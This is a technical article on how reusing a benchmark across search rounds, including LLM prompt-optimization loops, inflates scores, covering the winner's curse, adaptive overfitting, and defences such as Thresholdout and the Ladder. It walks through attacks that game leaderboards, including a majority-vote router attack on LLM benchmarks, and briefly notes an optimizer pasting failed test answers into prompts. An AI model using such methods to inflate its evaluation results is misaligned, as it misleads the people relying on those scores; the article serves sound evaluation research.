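# Reusing a benchmark across search rounds: selection bias, replayed items and fresh data

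## How repeated selection on the same items inflates a score

A benchmark is a set of test items, such as exam questions with known answers or programming tasks with automatic checks, on which researchers score a computer system. The score estimates how well the system will do on other items of the same kind. This estimate is sound as long as the test items played no part in building or choosing the system. If researchers instead try many versions on the same items and keep whichever scores best, the winning score will usually exceed the system's real ability, and over further rounds it can keep rising while the system gets no better.

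Decision analysts have long known this bias as the optimizer's curse. Companies that try out new features on a share of their users see it when a launched feature earns less than it did in the trial. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, study it in systems where a large language model (LLM) proposes changes to its own instructions and a program keeps the changes that score better on a small set of tasks. Most such systems use the same small set for the whole search.

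### The search loop

Suppose a developer wants a good prompt, the written instruction that a language model receives before each question. A program asks a language model for 20 variants of a starting prompt, runs each on the same 100 questions, and keeps the one with the most right answers. It then asks for 20 variants of that one and repeats the process with the same questions until the budget runs out.

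A **search round** is one cycle of proposing, scoring, and keeping or dropping a **candidate**. Here each candidate is a prompt, but in other searches it is a trained model or a program. The **incumbent** is the best candidate so far. The 100 questions form the **selection set**, which many papers call the validation set, because their scores decide which candidate is kept. A **held-out set** consists of items that have not been used for any decision in the search, and it is used only to estimate true performance. **Fresh items** come from the same source as the selection set but have not been used with the candidate or in any earlier selection.

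A test set is no longer held out once its results have influenced the design of a later model. In the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021) give the example of a researcher who evaluates one model on the test set and then has an idea for a second. The researcher no longer has a held-out set for evaluating the second model, because the first model's result has already shaped the second. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping several test sets and, after each round, using the old one as a validation set.

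### One round

Suppose all 20 candidates are equally good, and each would answer 70% of all questions of this kind correctly. On 100 questions, their scores vary by chance with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points, so a score of 65% or 75% is not unusual. The program takes the highest score. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, which here is 1.87 × 4.6 = 8.6 points, so the winner scores about 78.6% on average.

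On new questions the winner gets 70% on average, as any of the other 19 would. Rerunning it on the old questions would not reveal this. If the model gives the same answers each time, it will score 78.6% every time, because the luck was in which 100 questions the developer drew.

With 1,000 questions, the standard error drops to about 1.45 points and the winner scores about 72.7%. The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items. The bias grows much more slowly with the number of candidates. Hu and Tang give a multiplier of 1.03 for the best of 4 and 1.77 for the best of 16, and it is only about 2.5 for the best of 100. Five times as many candidates would raise the winner's score in the original example from 78.6% to roughly 81%.

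The example overstates the bias because it assumes that the candidates are equally good and that their luck is independent, and neither is true in practice. Twenty rewrites of one prompt tend to get the same questions right, so they share part of their luck, and that part gives none of them an advantage. Luck can only favor one candidate over another on questions where they disagree.

The inflation also depends on how much the candidates truly differ. Hu and Tang show that if true ability and luck both follow normal distributions across candidates, with standard deviations *s* and *e*, then on average a share *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²) of the winner's measured lead over the average candidate is real, and the rest is luck. Suppose true ability in the example varies around 70% with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, the same as for luck. The winner then scores about 82% but has a true ability of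 about 76%, so it is about six points better than a typical candidate and its score is still about six points too high.

The same arithmetic can be used to judge a reported gain. A *paired comparison* scores two candidates on the same items, so that the difficulty of the items cancels out. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) uses the standard error of the paired gain to calculate how large a gain the best of *k* candidates with no real improvement would show by chance. One run in the paper gained 6.0 points on the selection set, which was more than this chance level, and 4.36 points on held-out items.

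An acceptance rule can make even a single candidate's measured result misleading. A candidate that is truly worse than the incumbent by one standard error of the comparison is measured correctly on average, but the program accepts it only when luck makes it look better. Hu and Tang calculate that the measurement is too high by about 1.5 standard errors in those accepted cases. A loop whose proposals are mostly bad therefore overstates its progress more than one whose proposals are mostly neutral.

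### Inflation and overstatement

The **winner's curse** is the upward bias in a candidate's score that comes from selecting it because it scored best. Two quantities measure this bias. **Inflation** is the candidate's score on the selection set minus its score on held-out items. **Overstatement** is its gain over the starting prompt on the selection set minus its gain on held-out items. The two can differ considerably because overstatement also depends on the starting prompt's selection-set score, which may be high or low by chance.

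*SPLICE* (2026), a paper on evolving prompts piece by piece, reports an experiment on a sentiment-classification task in which the best prompt scored 59.9% on the selection set and 56.3% on the test set, an inflation of 3.6 points. The starting prompt scored 54.0% and 56.2%, so the selection set happened to understate it by 2.2 points. The search therefore appeared to gain 5.9 points when the gain on the test set was 0.1, an overstatement of 5.8 points. More than a third of that overstatement came from the starting prompt's low selection score, which a check of only the best prompt would miss.

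Some searches inflate the score less. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 optimization runs that returned an edited prompt gained an average of 7.9 points on the selection set and 5.2 on the test set, so about two thirds of the apparent gain carried over.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish two questions. The retrospective question is which candidate looked best on the items at hand. The operational question is how well the whole procedure will do on new tasks if we run the search with a given budget and deploy what it returns. The answers coincide when there is no search. Once the search uses the benchmark items to choose, the winner's score answers only the retrospective question, while people who deploy the system nearly always want the answer to the operational one.

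### What later rounds add

Suppose the loop runs for ten rounds and, for now, that each round's 20 candidates are independent of the earlier ones. The program then draws 200 candidates, and if all of them are equally good, the best one scores about 82%. This is the same bias as in one round, with more draws.

Real search loops build each round on the prompt they kept from the last, so the score climbs as later candidates keep most of the lucky answers of earlier ones. Suppose the incumbent has 78 of the 100 questions right, and each candidate is a light rewrite that keeps 90 of its answers and replaces the other ten, chosen at random, with new answers that are right 70% of the time. The average rewrite scores slightly lower, since it swaps some lucky answers for ordinary ones. But the best of 20 rewrites gains two or three questions and becomes the next incumbent. After ten rounds, the selection-set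 score is above 90%, while every prompt in the chain still gets 70% on new questions. This example is idealized, and actual rewrites change more answers and sometimes bring real improvements.

**Adaptive overfitting** is score inflation that builds up because later candidates depend on earlier scores on the same items. In *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) describe a feedback loop between the practitioner and the test set. A person tries a model, looks at its score and designs the next one, as the program does automatically. The ordinary guarantee for a test score assumes that the model is independent of the items, which is no longer true from the second model on. In the worst case, the possible error then grows much faster with the number of models than it does for a list of models fixed in advance, though popular benchmarks have held up far better than the worst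 case suggests.

Information about the selection set reaches later candidates through the scores, which determine which prompts become parents. Often the proposing model is also given the parent prompt's score, as in *SPLICE*, or examples of questions the incumbent got wrong, as in Hu and Tang's experiments. This feedback lets the model find real improvements, but the more it receives, the more closely it can fit its rewrites to those 100 questions.

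Reuse can also hide a real gain. The error in a measured gain is the new candidate's luck minus the incumbent's luck, so a lucky incumbent makes a new candidate's gain look smaller. The incumbent in the earlier example scores 78.6%, but its true accuracy is 70%. A wholly new candidate with a true accuracy of 75% has only about a one in five chance of scoring above 78.6% on the same 100 questions. Hu and Tang call this possibility lock-in, where the loop rejects good candidates because it once kept a lucky one. A loop on reused items may therefore inflate its score if new candidates inherit the incumbent's luck, or stall if they don't. The theory for a single round does not show which effect is larger.

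### Leakage is a different fault

Leakage, or data contamination, also makes benchmark scores too high, and people often confuse it with selection bias. It happens when benchmark items or their answers get into the material a system learned from. A model trained on the answers will score too high on its first test, even without any search. Selection bias doesn't depend on leakage. If a search program receives only one score per candidate and none of the questions, its results are still subject to the winner's curse in the first round and adaptive overfitting afterwards.

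A prompt optimizer may see the questions its candidates failed, and could paste them, with their answers, into the prompt. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* discusses this risk under the heading of verbatim overlap. A held-out set exposes this leakage through the prompt. Leakage through training data is harder to catch, because the held-out questions may have been in the training data too. Inflation would then look small even though the scores on both sets were too high.

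Separating the causes of an inflated score takes careful experimental design. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used 24 tasks for selection, then tested the result on 500 tasks that shared no topic with anything the optimizer had seen. The gain persisted but was smaller than on the 24 tasks, and the paper attributes the difference to selection on a small sample with a noisy judge rather than to memorized answers. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models improve the code that surrounds an AI agent, the final candidate's test score fell below the best selection-set score seen during the search in 115 of 162 runs. Either selection bias or a harder test set could produce that drop, and the paper claims only that the best visible score is optimistic. The discussion here is limited to selection and adaptation, since leakage has its own literature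 and remedies.

### Replayed items

The loop in the example scores every candidate on the same 100 questions. It could instead draw 100 new ones each round, or mix old and new. A **replay buffer** stores items from earlier rounds so that the program can reuse some of them. **Partial replay** means scoring each round on a mix of replayed and fresh items, such as 30 questions from the buffer and 70 that the search has never used. The old questions let the program compare a new candidate with the incumbent on the same items. Scores on the new questions don't reflect luck from earlier rounds, but the new questions require extra runs and add their own noise.

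The term "replay" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. The program stores its past experiences, each a record of a situation, an action, a reward and what followed, and learns from random samples of them. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, traces the idea to Lin in 1992. Replay lets the program use each experience many times, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that old experiences may come from a version of the program that behaved very differently from the current one. Reusing benchmark items has a different drawback, since earlier rounds have already favoured candidates that happen to do well on them.

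Researchers who score benchmark items this way rarely use the term "replay buffer". Some keep a shared core of items, as Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) do in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* They run the first ten candidates on all 300 items of the selection set, then score each later candidate on 60, made up of a fixed core that every candidate shares and a few items chosen for that candidate alone. Those few items are not strictly fresh, because they come from the same 300. Other researchers use anchor items, which stay in a test from one period to the next so that scores remain comparable.

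Elitist racing is the method closest to partial replay. López-Ibáñez and colleagues describe it in *The irace package*, which presents a tool for tuning algorithm settings. It ensures that the best settings the tool returns are also those it has run on the most test problems. A reply in the user group thread *Final best solution is not the best found* explains why with an extreme case. If the best settings so far have run on 100 problems and new settings have run on five, a better average on those five is a poor reason to discard the old ones.

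Replayed items can have uses other than selection. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeats earlier game tasks while an agent keeps revising itself, and also tests the agent on unseen tasks. The repeated tasks trigger no revisions, so they measure what the agent has retained. In 8 of 18 pairings of method and game, the agent did worse on the repeated tasks than it had the first time, although it improved on unseen tasks of the same difficulty in 16 of the 18.

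Papers use "replay" in different senses. In *Tree Sampling for Reinforcement Learning in Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep a "replay buffer" of prompts that once led to a record score, not of benchmark items. Luo and colleagues use "replay" for holding a finished search's candidates fixed and checking which one an evaluation scheme that needs fewer resources would have picked. A plainer name for this is re-scoring a recorded search, and it involves no buffer.

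## What theory says about reusing a test set

The winner's curse is bounded as long as nobody used the test items to choose the candidates. Two standard inequalities give the bound, and working through them shows which step fails once a search adapts to its scores.

### Models chosen before anyone sees a score

Take one model and score it on *n* items drawn at random. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its score differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2ε²*n*). Now take *k* models. By the union bound, the chance that at least one score is that far off is no larger than the sum of the separate chances:

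P(some score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2*k* exp(−2ε²*n*)

To be 95% sure that no score is off by more than ε, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve:

ε = √( ln(2*k* / 0.05) / 2*n* )

For 1,000 models and 10,000 items, ln(40,000) is 10.6 and the margin ε is √(10.6 / 20,000), or 2.3 percentage points. It would be 1.4 points for a single model and 3.0 points for a million. The margin is of order √(log *k* / *n*), so it grows slowly with the number of models.

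The guarantee covers all 1,000 scores at once, so it also covers the best one. For the earlier example of 20 prompts and 100 questions, it gives a margin of 18 points, about twice the average bias of 8.6, because it allows for an unlucky draw of questions and any correlation among the prompts' scores.

### One submission that uses the scores

The guarantee holds only if someone could have listed all 1,000 models before seeing any score on those items. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on leaderboards for machine-learning competitions, describes an attack that shows how much this condition matters.

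Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and an attacker who knows nothing about the subject can submit answers and see the score. The attacker submits 1,000 sets of coin flips, whose scores have a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The attacker then reverses every answer in each set that scored below 50%, so a score of 49.6% becomes 50.4%. The sets now average about 50.4%, because a normal variable's average distance from its mean is √(2/π) standard deviations, which here is 0.5 × √(2/π), or about 0.4 points. For the final submission, the attacker gives each question the majority answer of the 1,000 resulting sets.

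Each set has about a 0.504 probability of being right on any one question. The number of right votes out of 1,000 therefore has a mean of 504 and a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.25), or 15.8. The majority is right when more than 500 votes are right. Since 500 is 0.25 standard deviations below the mean, the vote scores about 60% on the test. On new questions, the sets are still coin flips, whether or not they were reversed, so the vote is right half the time.

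The vote's score depends only on the ratio of submissions to items, *k*/*n*. For small ratios it is about 0.5 + 0.32 √(*k*/*n*), and here *k*/*n* is 0.1. Blum and Hardt's version discards the answer sets that score below half, which halves the number of votes and gives a score of about 57%. They ran it on a simulated competition with 12,000 answers per submission, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. The public score became strongly biased, while accuracy on the other 8,000 answers stayed close to one half.

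Only one of the 1,001 submissions depended on earlier scores, yet its score was off by ten points when the formula allowed 2.3. The margin was too small because *k* counted only the submitted models. The attacker could have kept or reversed each of the 1,000 sets, which gives 2<sup>1000</sup> possible final votes, and used the scores to choose one that suited these particular questions. Replacing *k* with 2<sup>1000</sup> in the formula gives a margin of 18.7 points, which covers the attack. Hardt and Recht make the same argument for any analyst. A score on *n* items can take *n* + 1 values, each of which may lead to a different next model, so *k* rounds allow about (*n* + 1)<sup>*k*</sup> possible models. The logarithm in the formula turns this into a margin of order √(*k* log *n* / *n*). The vote produces an error of order √(*k*/*n*), so for exact scores the guarantee can be improved by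 at most the logarithmic factor.

The attack is harder when questions have more possible answers. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that with *m* possible answers an attacker needs at least about *m* times as many submissions for the same bias. They also attacked ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, using a good model's predictions to narrow the choices for each photograph to the most likely labels. Their best attack gained about 3 points from 5,000 submissions on 50,000 photographs. The same ratio of submissions to test items, 0.1, gives 10 points on yes-or-no questions.

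### How many items adaptive questions need

Theorists describe a test set as a tool for answering questions about a population, such as how often a given model is right. The operator holds *n* items and has to answer *k* questions, each to within ε. The questions are *adaptive* if the analyst can see earlier answers before choosing the next question.

The simplest safe method is to collect new items for every question, which takes about *k*/ε² items for *k* questions. Nissim, Smith and colleagues (2018) note in *The Limits of Post-Selection Generalization* that reporting exact scores on one reused set also takes about *k*/ε² items in the worst case. Reusing items therefore saves an operator almost no items against a determined attacker, unless the operator alters the reported scores in some way.

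*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) introduced such a change, adding random noise to each answer. The number of items needed then grows with about √*k* instead of *k*, where *k* is the number of questions, and later analyses brought the requirement to √*k*/ε². The idea comes from differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about a data set without revealing much about any one entry. If replacing one item barely changes the probability of any answer, an analyst who sees only the answers can't learn enough about the particular items to build a model that suits them and no others. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) used this idea to build Thresholdout, a practical method for reusing a held-out set.

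The survey *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) gives the standard deviation of the noise as about *k*<sup>1/4</sup>/√*n* for *k* questions and *n* items. For 1,000 questions and 10,000 items this is 5.6 points, while the coin-flip scores have a spread of only half a point. With this much noise, the attacker reverses sets almost at random, and the final vote is right on only about 51% of the reused items. But honest users also get answers that are off by several points, too much for comparing two similar models. With a million items the noise would be about 0.6 points.

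In *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (November 2026) reduced the requirement to √*k*/ε + 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, and verified their results in the proof-checking language Lean. The older method multiplied the factor for adaptivity, √*k*, by the factor for precision, 1/ε². In the new method, the 1/ε² term is added once and does not grow with the number of questions.

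| Setting | Items needed | A million questions, ε = 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Questions chosen in advance | log *k* / ε² | 35,000 |
| Adaptive, new items for every question | *k* / ε² | 2.5 billion |
| Adaptive, exact scores on reused items | *k* / ε² | 2.5 billion |
| Adaptive, noisy scores, older method | √*k* / ε² | 2.5 million |
| Adaptive, noisy scores, 2026 method | √*k* / ε + 1/ε² | 52,500 |

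The last column leaves out constants and, for adaptive questions, logarithmic factors. It shows how the methods compare for large *k* but is a poor guide to how large a real test set needs to be.

Most searches test candidates in batches, so using fresh data takes far fewer items than the table suggests. All the candidates in one search round can share a set of new items, because none of them depends on the others' scores. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) calls such a sequence *r*-round adaptive, and the 2017 survey gives its error as about √(*r* log *k* / *n*). Splitting the items into *r* parts and using one part per round achieves this error. For ten rounds of 20 prompts and an error of at most 5 points, the first formula requires about 1,800 new items per round, or 18,000 in all, compared with 360,000 if every prompt had its own new items.

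The √*k* can't be improved in general. *On Differential Privacy and Adaptive Data Analysis with Bounded Space* (2023) gives an efficient method that needs about √*k* items to answer *k* adaptive questions at a fixed accuracy. It also proves that no efficient method can work with substantially fewer, on the standard cryptographic assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. So *n* items can support about *n*² adaptive questions. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) adds that even a method with unlimited computing power can't answer many more than *n*², unless the number of distinct possible items is small enough relative to *n*. In that case, some methods can answer far more questions, but they need an impractical amount of computation.

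*Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* (2024) gives a lower bound of √*k*/ε for the dependence on precision. Nissim and colleagues prove a larger lower bound, √*k*/ε², for methods whose answers prevent an analyst from finding a question on which the sample and the population differ noticeably. Gribelyuk and colleagues get below √*k*/ε² because they require only that the answers be close to the truth about the population.

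### What the worst case assumes

All these rates hold even against the most harmful analyst. In the game Nissim and colleagues define, the analyst first chooses the population. The operator then draws a sample from it, and the analyst may ask any *k* questions, each after seeing the earlier answers. The analyst already knows the right answer to every question and uses the operator's answers only to learn which items are in the sample. The operator fails if even one answer is off by more than ε.

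Cohen and colleagues describe such an attack on an operator who uses no randomness. The analyst lists every sample the operator might hold and works out what the operator would answer for each. The analyst can always find a question for which any accurate answer rules out a constant fraction of the remaining samples. With *N* possible items there are at most *N*<sup>*n*</sup> samples, so about *n* log *N* questions leave only one. The analyst then asks a question whose answer on this sample is wrong for the population. Working out all the operator's possible answers would take an enormous amount of computing. Against analysts with ordinary computers, a method without true randomness can still answer about *n*² questions.

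A developer who is improving a prompt is in a very different position. Developers use a test set because they don't know the true accuracy of their candidates. Their candidates resemble one another, and they mainly care about the best score. Feldman and colleagues think a well-meaning practitioner is unlikely to carry out their stronger attacks by accident. The plain majority vote is a more plausible accident because it requires no knowledge of the population. Hardt and Recht also point out that it resembles ensembling, the common practice of combining the predictions of several models.

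One explanation for the good record of public benchmarks is that researchers respond only to clear improvements. They then behave as if they were following the Ladder, Blum and Hardt's leaderboard rule, which releases a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best. Under that rule, the number of items needed for a fixed accuracy grows only with log *k*.

### Several notions of best

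That explanation assumes a single ranking. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, study benchmarks that score each model on *d* criteria, such as its error rates on different tasks. After each submission, a user chooses any weighting of the criteria, and the operator reports only the best weighted score so far. Allouah and Duchi calculate how many items the operator needs to keep every report accurate through *k* adaptive submissions.

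With one ranking, or any fixed number of criteria, the number of test items needed grows with log *k*. But it grows exponentially with the number of criteria, *d*. At a fixed accuracy, and up to constants, it is at least log *k* plus the smaller of √*k* and exp(*cd*), where *c* is a constant. Once *d* reaches a constant multiple of log *k*, the operator needs about √*k* items, as many as it would take to answer every adaptive question, so reporting the best score no longer offers any protection.

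Allouah and Duchi explain this with **frontier capacity**, the largest number of submissions that can each, in turn, become the best by a set margin under some allowed weighting. In their two-dimensional example, three models have error rates on two tasks of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1). If a user weights the tasks equally, the first model's average error is 0.5 and the second's is 0.4, so the second becomes the best by 0.1. The third model's average error is also 0.5, so it sets no record under equal weights. But if a user looks only at the second task, the third model's error is 0.1, compared with 0.9 and 0.4 for the other two, so it becomes the best by 0.3. All three models have been the best at some point, each by at least 0.1.

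When submissions are judged by a single error rate between 0 and 1, at most 11 in a row can each beat all earlier ones by 0.1, because the lowest error can fall by that much only ten times. If users may judge by any one of ten criteria but not combine them, the limit is 101. If they may combine the criteria with any weights, the limit grows exponentially with the number of criteria. For a simulation with 36 criteria, Allouah and Duchi constructed 4,096 error profiles, each of which beat all earlier ones by a fixed margin under its own weighting.

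Each new best score that is released reveals some information about the test items. An attacker can submit a model that is certain to be best under a chosen weighting and vary its errors slightly according to any question of interest, so that the reported score contains the answer. Hiding the scores and naming only the winner doesn't prevent this. The attacker can submit two models that differ only in that one's performance depends on the unknown answer and the other's on a known threshold. The winner's name shows whether the answer or the threshold is larger, and the attacker can find the answer by repeating this a few times with new thresholds.

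The same paper proposes a defence called Frontier Ladder. It records a new profile only if the profile improves on the earlier ones by a margin under some allowed weighting, and it adds noise to what it records. Apart from the logarithmic term, its requirement grows with the square root of the frontier capacity, which matches the lower bound except for smaller factors. Operators can lower the requirement by allowing fewer weightings, but this leaves some users without the comparison they need.

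### An attack on language-model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi tested the danger on archived results from four benchmarks for language models. They used a separate set of items to choose two models with complementary errors, then created thousands of routers, each of which randomly assigns each prompt to one of the two models. The archive already held both models' scores on every item, so scoring a router took no new computation. As in the coin-flip attack, the last submission was a majority vote, here among the routers whose released scores looked good.

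The attacker received one of two kinds of restricted feedback. Under *scalar feedback*, the operator released a score only when a router set a new record for the average over all tasks. Under *Pareto feedback*, the operator released a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all tasks and better on at least one. For each benchmark, Allouah and Duchi ran 250 trials with different random splits into reused and held-out items. The score gap in the table is the 90th percentile, across trials, of the largest difference during a trial between the published best score and the best held-out score so far. A false winner is a final router that ranked first against the real models on the reused items but not on the held-out ones.

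| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused items | Submissions | Score gap in points, Pareto / scalar | False-winner rate, Pareto / scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 32,768 | 6.36 / 3.86 | 93.2% / 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 2,048 | 10.54 / 7.22 | 88.4% / 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 32,768 | 4.62 / 2.00 | 99.2% / 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 32,768 | 11.93 / 3.48 | 100% / 61.2% |
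| Average | | | | 8.36 / 4.14 | 95.2% / 48.5% |

Pareto feedback gave a larger gap than scalar feedback on all four benchmarks because it showed the attacker more scores. On HELM Capabilities, it released the scores of about 1,018 random routers per trial, while scalar feedback released the scores of about two. No final router ranked first on the held-out items in any trial.

Only part of the gap comes from the attack. On HELM Lite with scalar feedback, a random router set a record only about twice in 250 trials, so the attacker had almost no routers to combine by vote, yet the gap was still 2.00 points. Most of that must be the ordinary difference between two random sets of items. Scalar feedback still produced false winners in nearly half of all trials on average. The rate was highest on LiveBench, which had only 204 reused items.

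The attack also involved far more submissions than ordinary use, between 10 and 31 for every reused item. On some benchmarks, a false winner had few real models to beat, with 14 on HELM Lite and seven on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

Requiring a clear improvement before releasing results reduced the harm from reusing the test set. With Pareto feedback, the false-winner rate on HELM Capabilities fell from 93.2% to 66.8% when the operator released results only for routers that beat all earlier ones by more than half a point under some weighting. With scalar feedback and the same margin on the overall average, it fell from 56.0% to 8.4%. Much larger margins made the published scores less accurate again, because the operator also withheld results for routers that were real improvements.

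Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary model development runs into this problem. Their routers were random, and the attacker's only aim was to exploit the feedback. Real developers submit models that resemble one another and may use only a little of what a leaderboard shows, so the number of models that become best under some weighting may be small. But a high rank is now worth a lot of money, which gives developers a reason to game the evaluation. To settle the question, researchers would have to trace which comparisons guided each later model and check whether its gains persist on fresh samples from the same population.

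## Evaluation systems that limit what a test set reveals

An analyst can fit a model to a hidden test set only by using the operator's answers. Dwork and colleagues generalize the earlier count of possible models. If everything the analyst has learned from the test set fits into *b* bits, there are at most 2<sup>*b*</sup> models the analyst could choose next. An operator can therefore make a test set last longer by giving shorter or more predictable answers.

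The table shows the effect for 1,000 submissions and 10,000 items. It uses the earlier margin formula, with *k* as the number of models the analyst could have submitted.

| What the operator reveals after each submission | Possible models | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 2.3 points |
| Pass or fail, with at most five passes in all | 1.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 4.4 points |
| Pass or fail, with any number of passes | 2<sup>1000</sup> | 18.7 points |
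| The exact score | about 10,001<sup>1000</sup> | 68 points |

The second row does far better than the third because a long run of fails is easy to predict and so carries little information. Thresholdout, the Ladder and the generic holdout all rely on this. Most of their answers are uninformative, and they limit the number of informative ones.

### Thresholdout

Thresholdout gives the analyst full access to one data set and restricted access to another. The operator sets a threshold *T*, a noise scale σ and a budget *B*, and the program then works as follows.

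1. The analyst studies the training set in any way at all. Only the program can read the holdout.
2. The analyst asks for an average, such as how often a model is right, and the program computes it on both sets.
3. If the two averages differ by less than *T*, the program returns the training average. The analyst could have computed that number alone, and so learns only that the holdout agrees.
4. If they differ by more than *T*, the program returns the holdout average with random noise of scale σ, and subtracts one from *B*.
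5. When *B* reaches zero, the program stops answering.

Suppose *T* is 4 points and *B* is 10. If a model scores 72% on the training set and 71% on the holdout, the program returns 72% and the budget stays at 10. If a model scores 80% and 70%, the program returns a number near 70% and the budget falls to 9. The program also adds noise to the threshold, so an analyst can't locate the holdout average by searching for the exact point where the answer changes.

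The noise makes the program differentially private. If the operator swaps one holdout item for a new one from the same source, the answers hardly change, so the analyst's next model hardly changes either. The model is therefore about as likely to be right on the old item as on the new one, and its average accuracy on the holdout is close to its true accuracy. This holds for any analyst, because nothing an analyst does with private answers can make them less private.

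Each noisy answer weakens privacy, but the total loss grows only with the square root of the number of answers. With the sparse vector technique, only disagreements add to this loss. The number of items needed therefore grows with √*B*, where *B* is the number of disagreements allowed, and with the logarithm of the number of questions. A holdout of *n* items can support a number of questions exponential in *n*, as long as the disagreements stay below about *n*².

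The constants in the proof are very large. The theorem requires about 69 million holdout items for 1,000 questions, a budget of 10 and an error of at most 5 points with 95% probability. Collecting new items for every question would take about 2.1 million. Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend these settings for direct use, and they used much weaker ones in their own experiment.

In that experiment, Dwork and colleagues generated 20,000 points, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label of +1 or −1, and split them equally into a training set and a holdout. Because the labels were random, no classifier can be right more than half the time on new points. A simulated analyst measured how each attribute correlated with the label on both sets, and kept it if the two correlations had the same sign and both exceeded one standard error in absolute value. About 500 attributes pass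 this check by chance. The analyst then took up to 500 of the attributes that passed and predicted each label from the sum of their values, reversing the sign of the values for attributes with a negative correlation.

With an ordinary holdout, this classifier appeared to be right more than 63% of the time on both the training set and the holdout. This happens for much the same reason as in the coin-flip attack. Attributes that pass have an average holdout correlation of about 1.53 standard errors, or 0.0153, so 500 of them shift the sum by about 7.6 towards the right label. The sum has a standard deviation of √500, or 22.4, so the shift is 0.34 standard deviations, which gives the right sign 63% of the time. Cross-validation would not have helped, because the analyst would still have used the same data to choose the attributes and to test the classifier.

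When the analyst checked the correlations through Thresholdout, with *T* set to 4 points, the classifier did not overfit the holdout. The reported accuracy was still off by up to 4 points, because the program returns the training average when it differs from the holdout average by less than *T*. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes had a real correlation with the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

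Thresholdout suits an analyst whose training results usually hold up on the holdout set. A prompt search that fits its rewrites closely to a few training questions would constantly produce training scores that disagree with the holdout scores, and would soon use up Thresholdout's budget for such disagreements.

### The Ladder

The Ladder has no training set and tracks one number, the score of the best submission so far. The operator chooses a step size η. If a submission beats the displayed score by more than η, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old one.

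Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, points out that rounding already produces most of the Ladder's effect. If a leaderboard shows each participant's best score so far, rounded to the nearest η, the displayed score changes only when a submission beats it by at least η/2. Operators can therefore imitate the Ladder by rounding scores and showing only each participant's best.

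Blum and Hardt also propose a parameter-free version, so the operator doesn't have to choose η. It compares the new submission with the best one so far, item by item, and updates the best score if the gain exceeds one standard error of the paired difference. It then shows the score rounded to the nearest single item.

The example below applies each rule to five submissions on a test of 10,000 items, with η at 1 point. For the parameter-free version, assume that for each submission there are 800 items on which either it or the current best is right, but not both. The standard error of the difference between their scores is then about 0.28 points.

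| Submission | Actual score | Ladder shows | Rounded record shows | Parameter-free version shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% | 70% | 70% | 70.30% |
| 2 | 64.0% | 70% | 70% | 70.30% |
| 3 | 71.6% | 72% | 72% | 71.60% |
| 4 | 72.7% | 72% | 73% | 72.70% |
| 5 | 73.4% | 73% | 73% | 73.40% |

The fourth submission beats the third by 1.1 points but gets no credit from the Ladder, because the leaderboard rounded the third's score up to 72% and now requires more than 73%. The fourth submission gets the same reply as the second, which was the worst of the five.

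The guarantee follows from the counting rule. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so there can be at most about 1/η records, and only records carry much information. The displayed score may be off by about η because the leaderboard ignores smaller gains, and by about √(log *k* / η*n*) because of the information in the records. Reducing η shrinks the first error and increases the second. The two are equal when η is about (log *k* / *n*)<sup>1/3</sup>, and the total error is then of the same order.

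For 1,000 submissions and 10,000 items, the published bound is lowest with a step of about 6 points, which guarantees an error of at most about 18 points. With a million items, the bound falls to about 4 points. A more careful count would lower these figures, but halving the error would still take eight times as many items, compared with four times as many for an ordinary score. In return, extra submissions raise the bound very little.

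Blum and Hardt first tested the parameter-free Ladder with the same simulated coin-flip attack they had used on the ordinary leaderboard, except that the attacker used a better strategy and combined by vote only the submissions that had set a record. The Ladder's score stayed within the range expected for the best of that many random guesses. Each record makes the next one less likely, so 1,000 independent guesses set only seven or eight records on average, which is too few for a useful vote.

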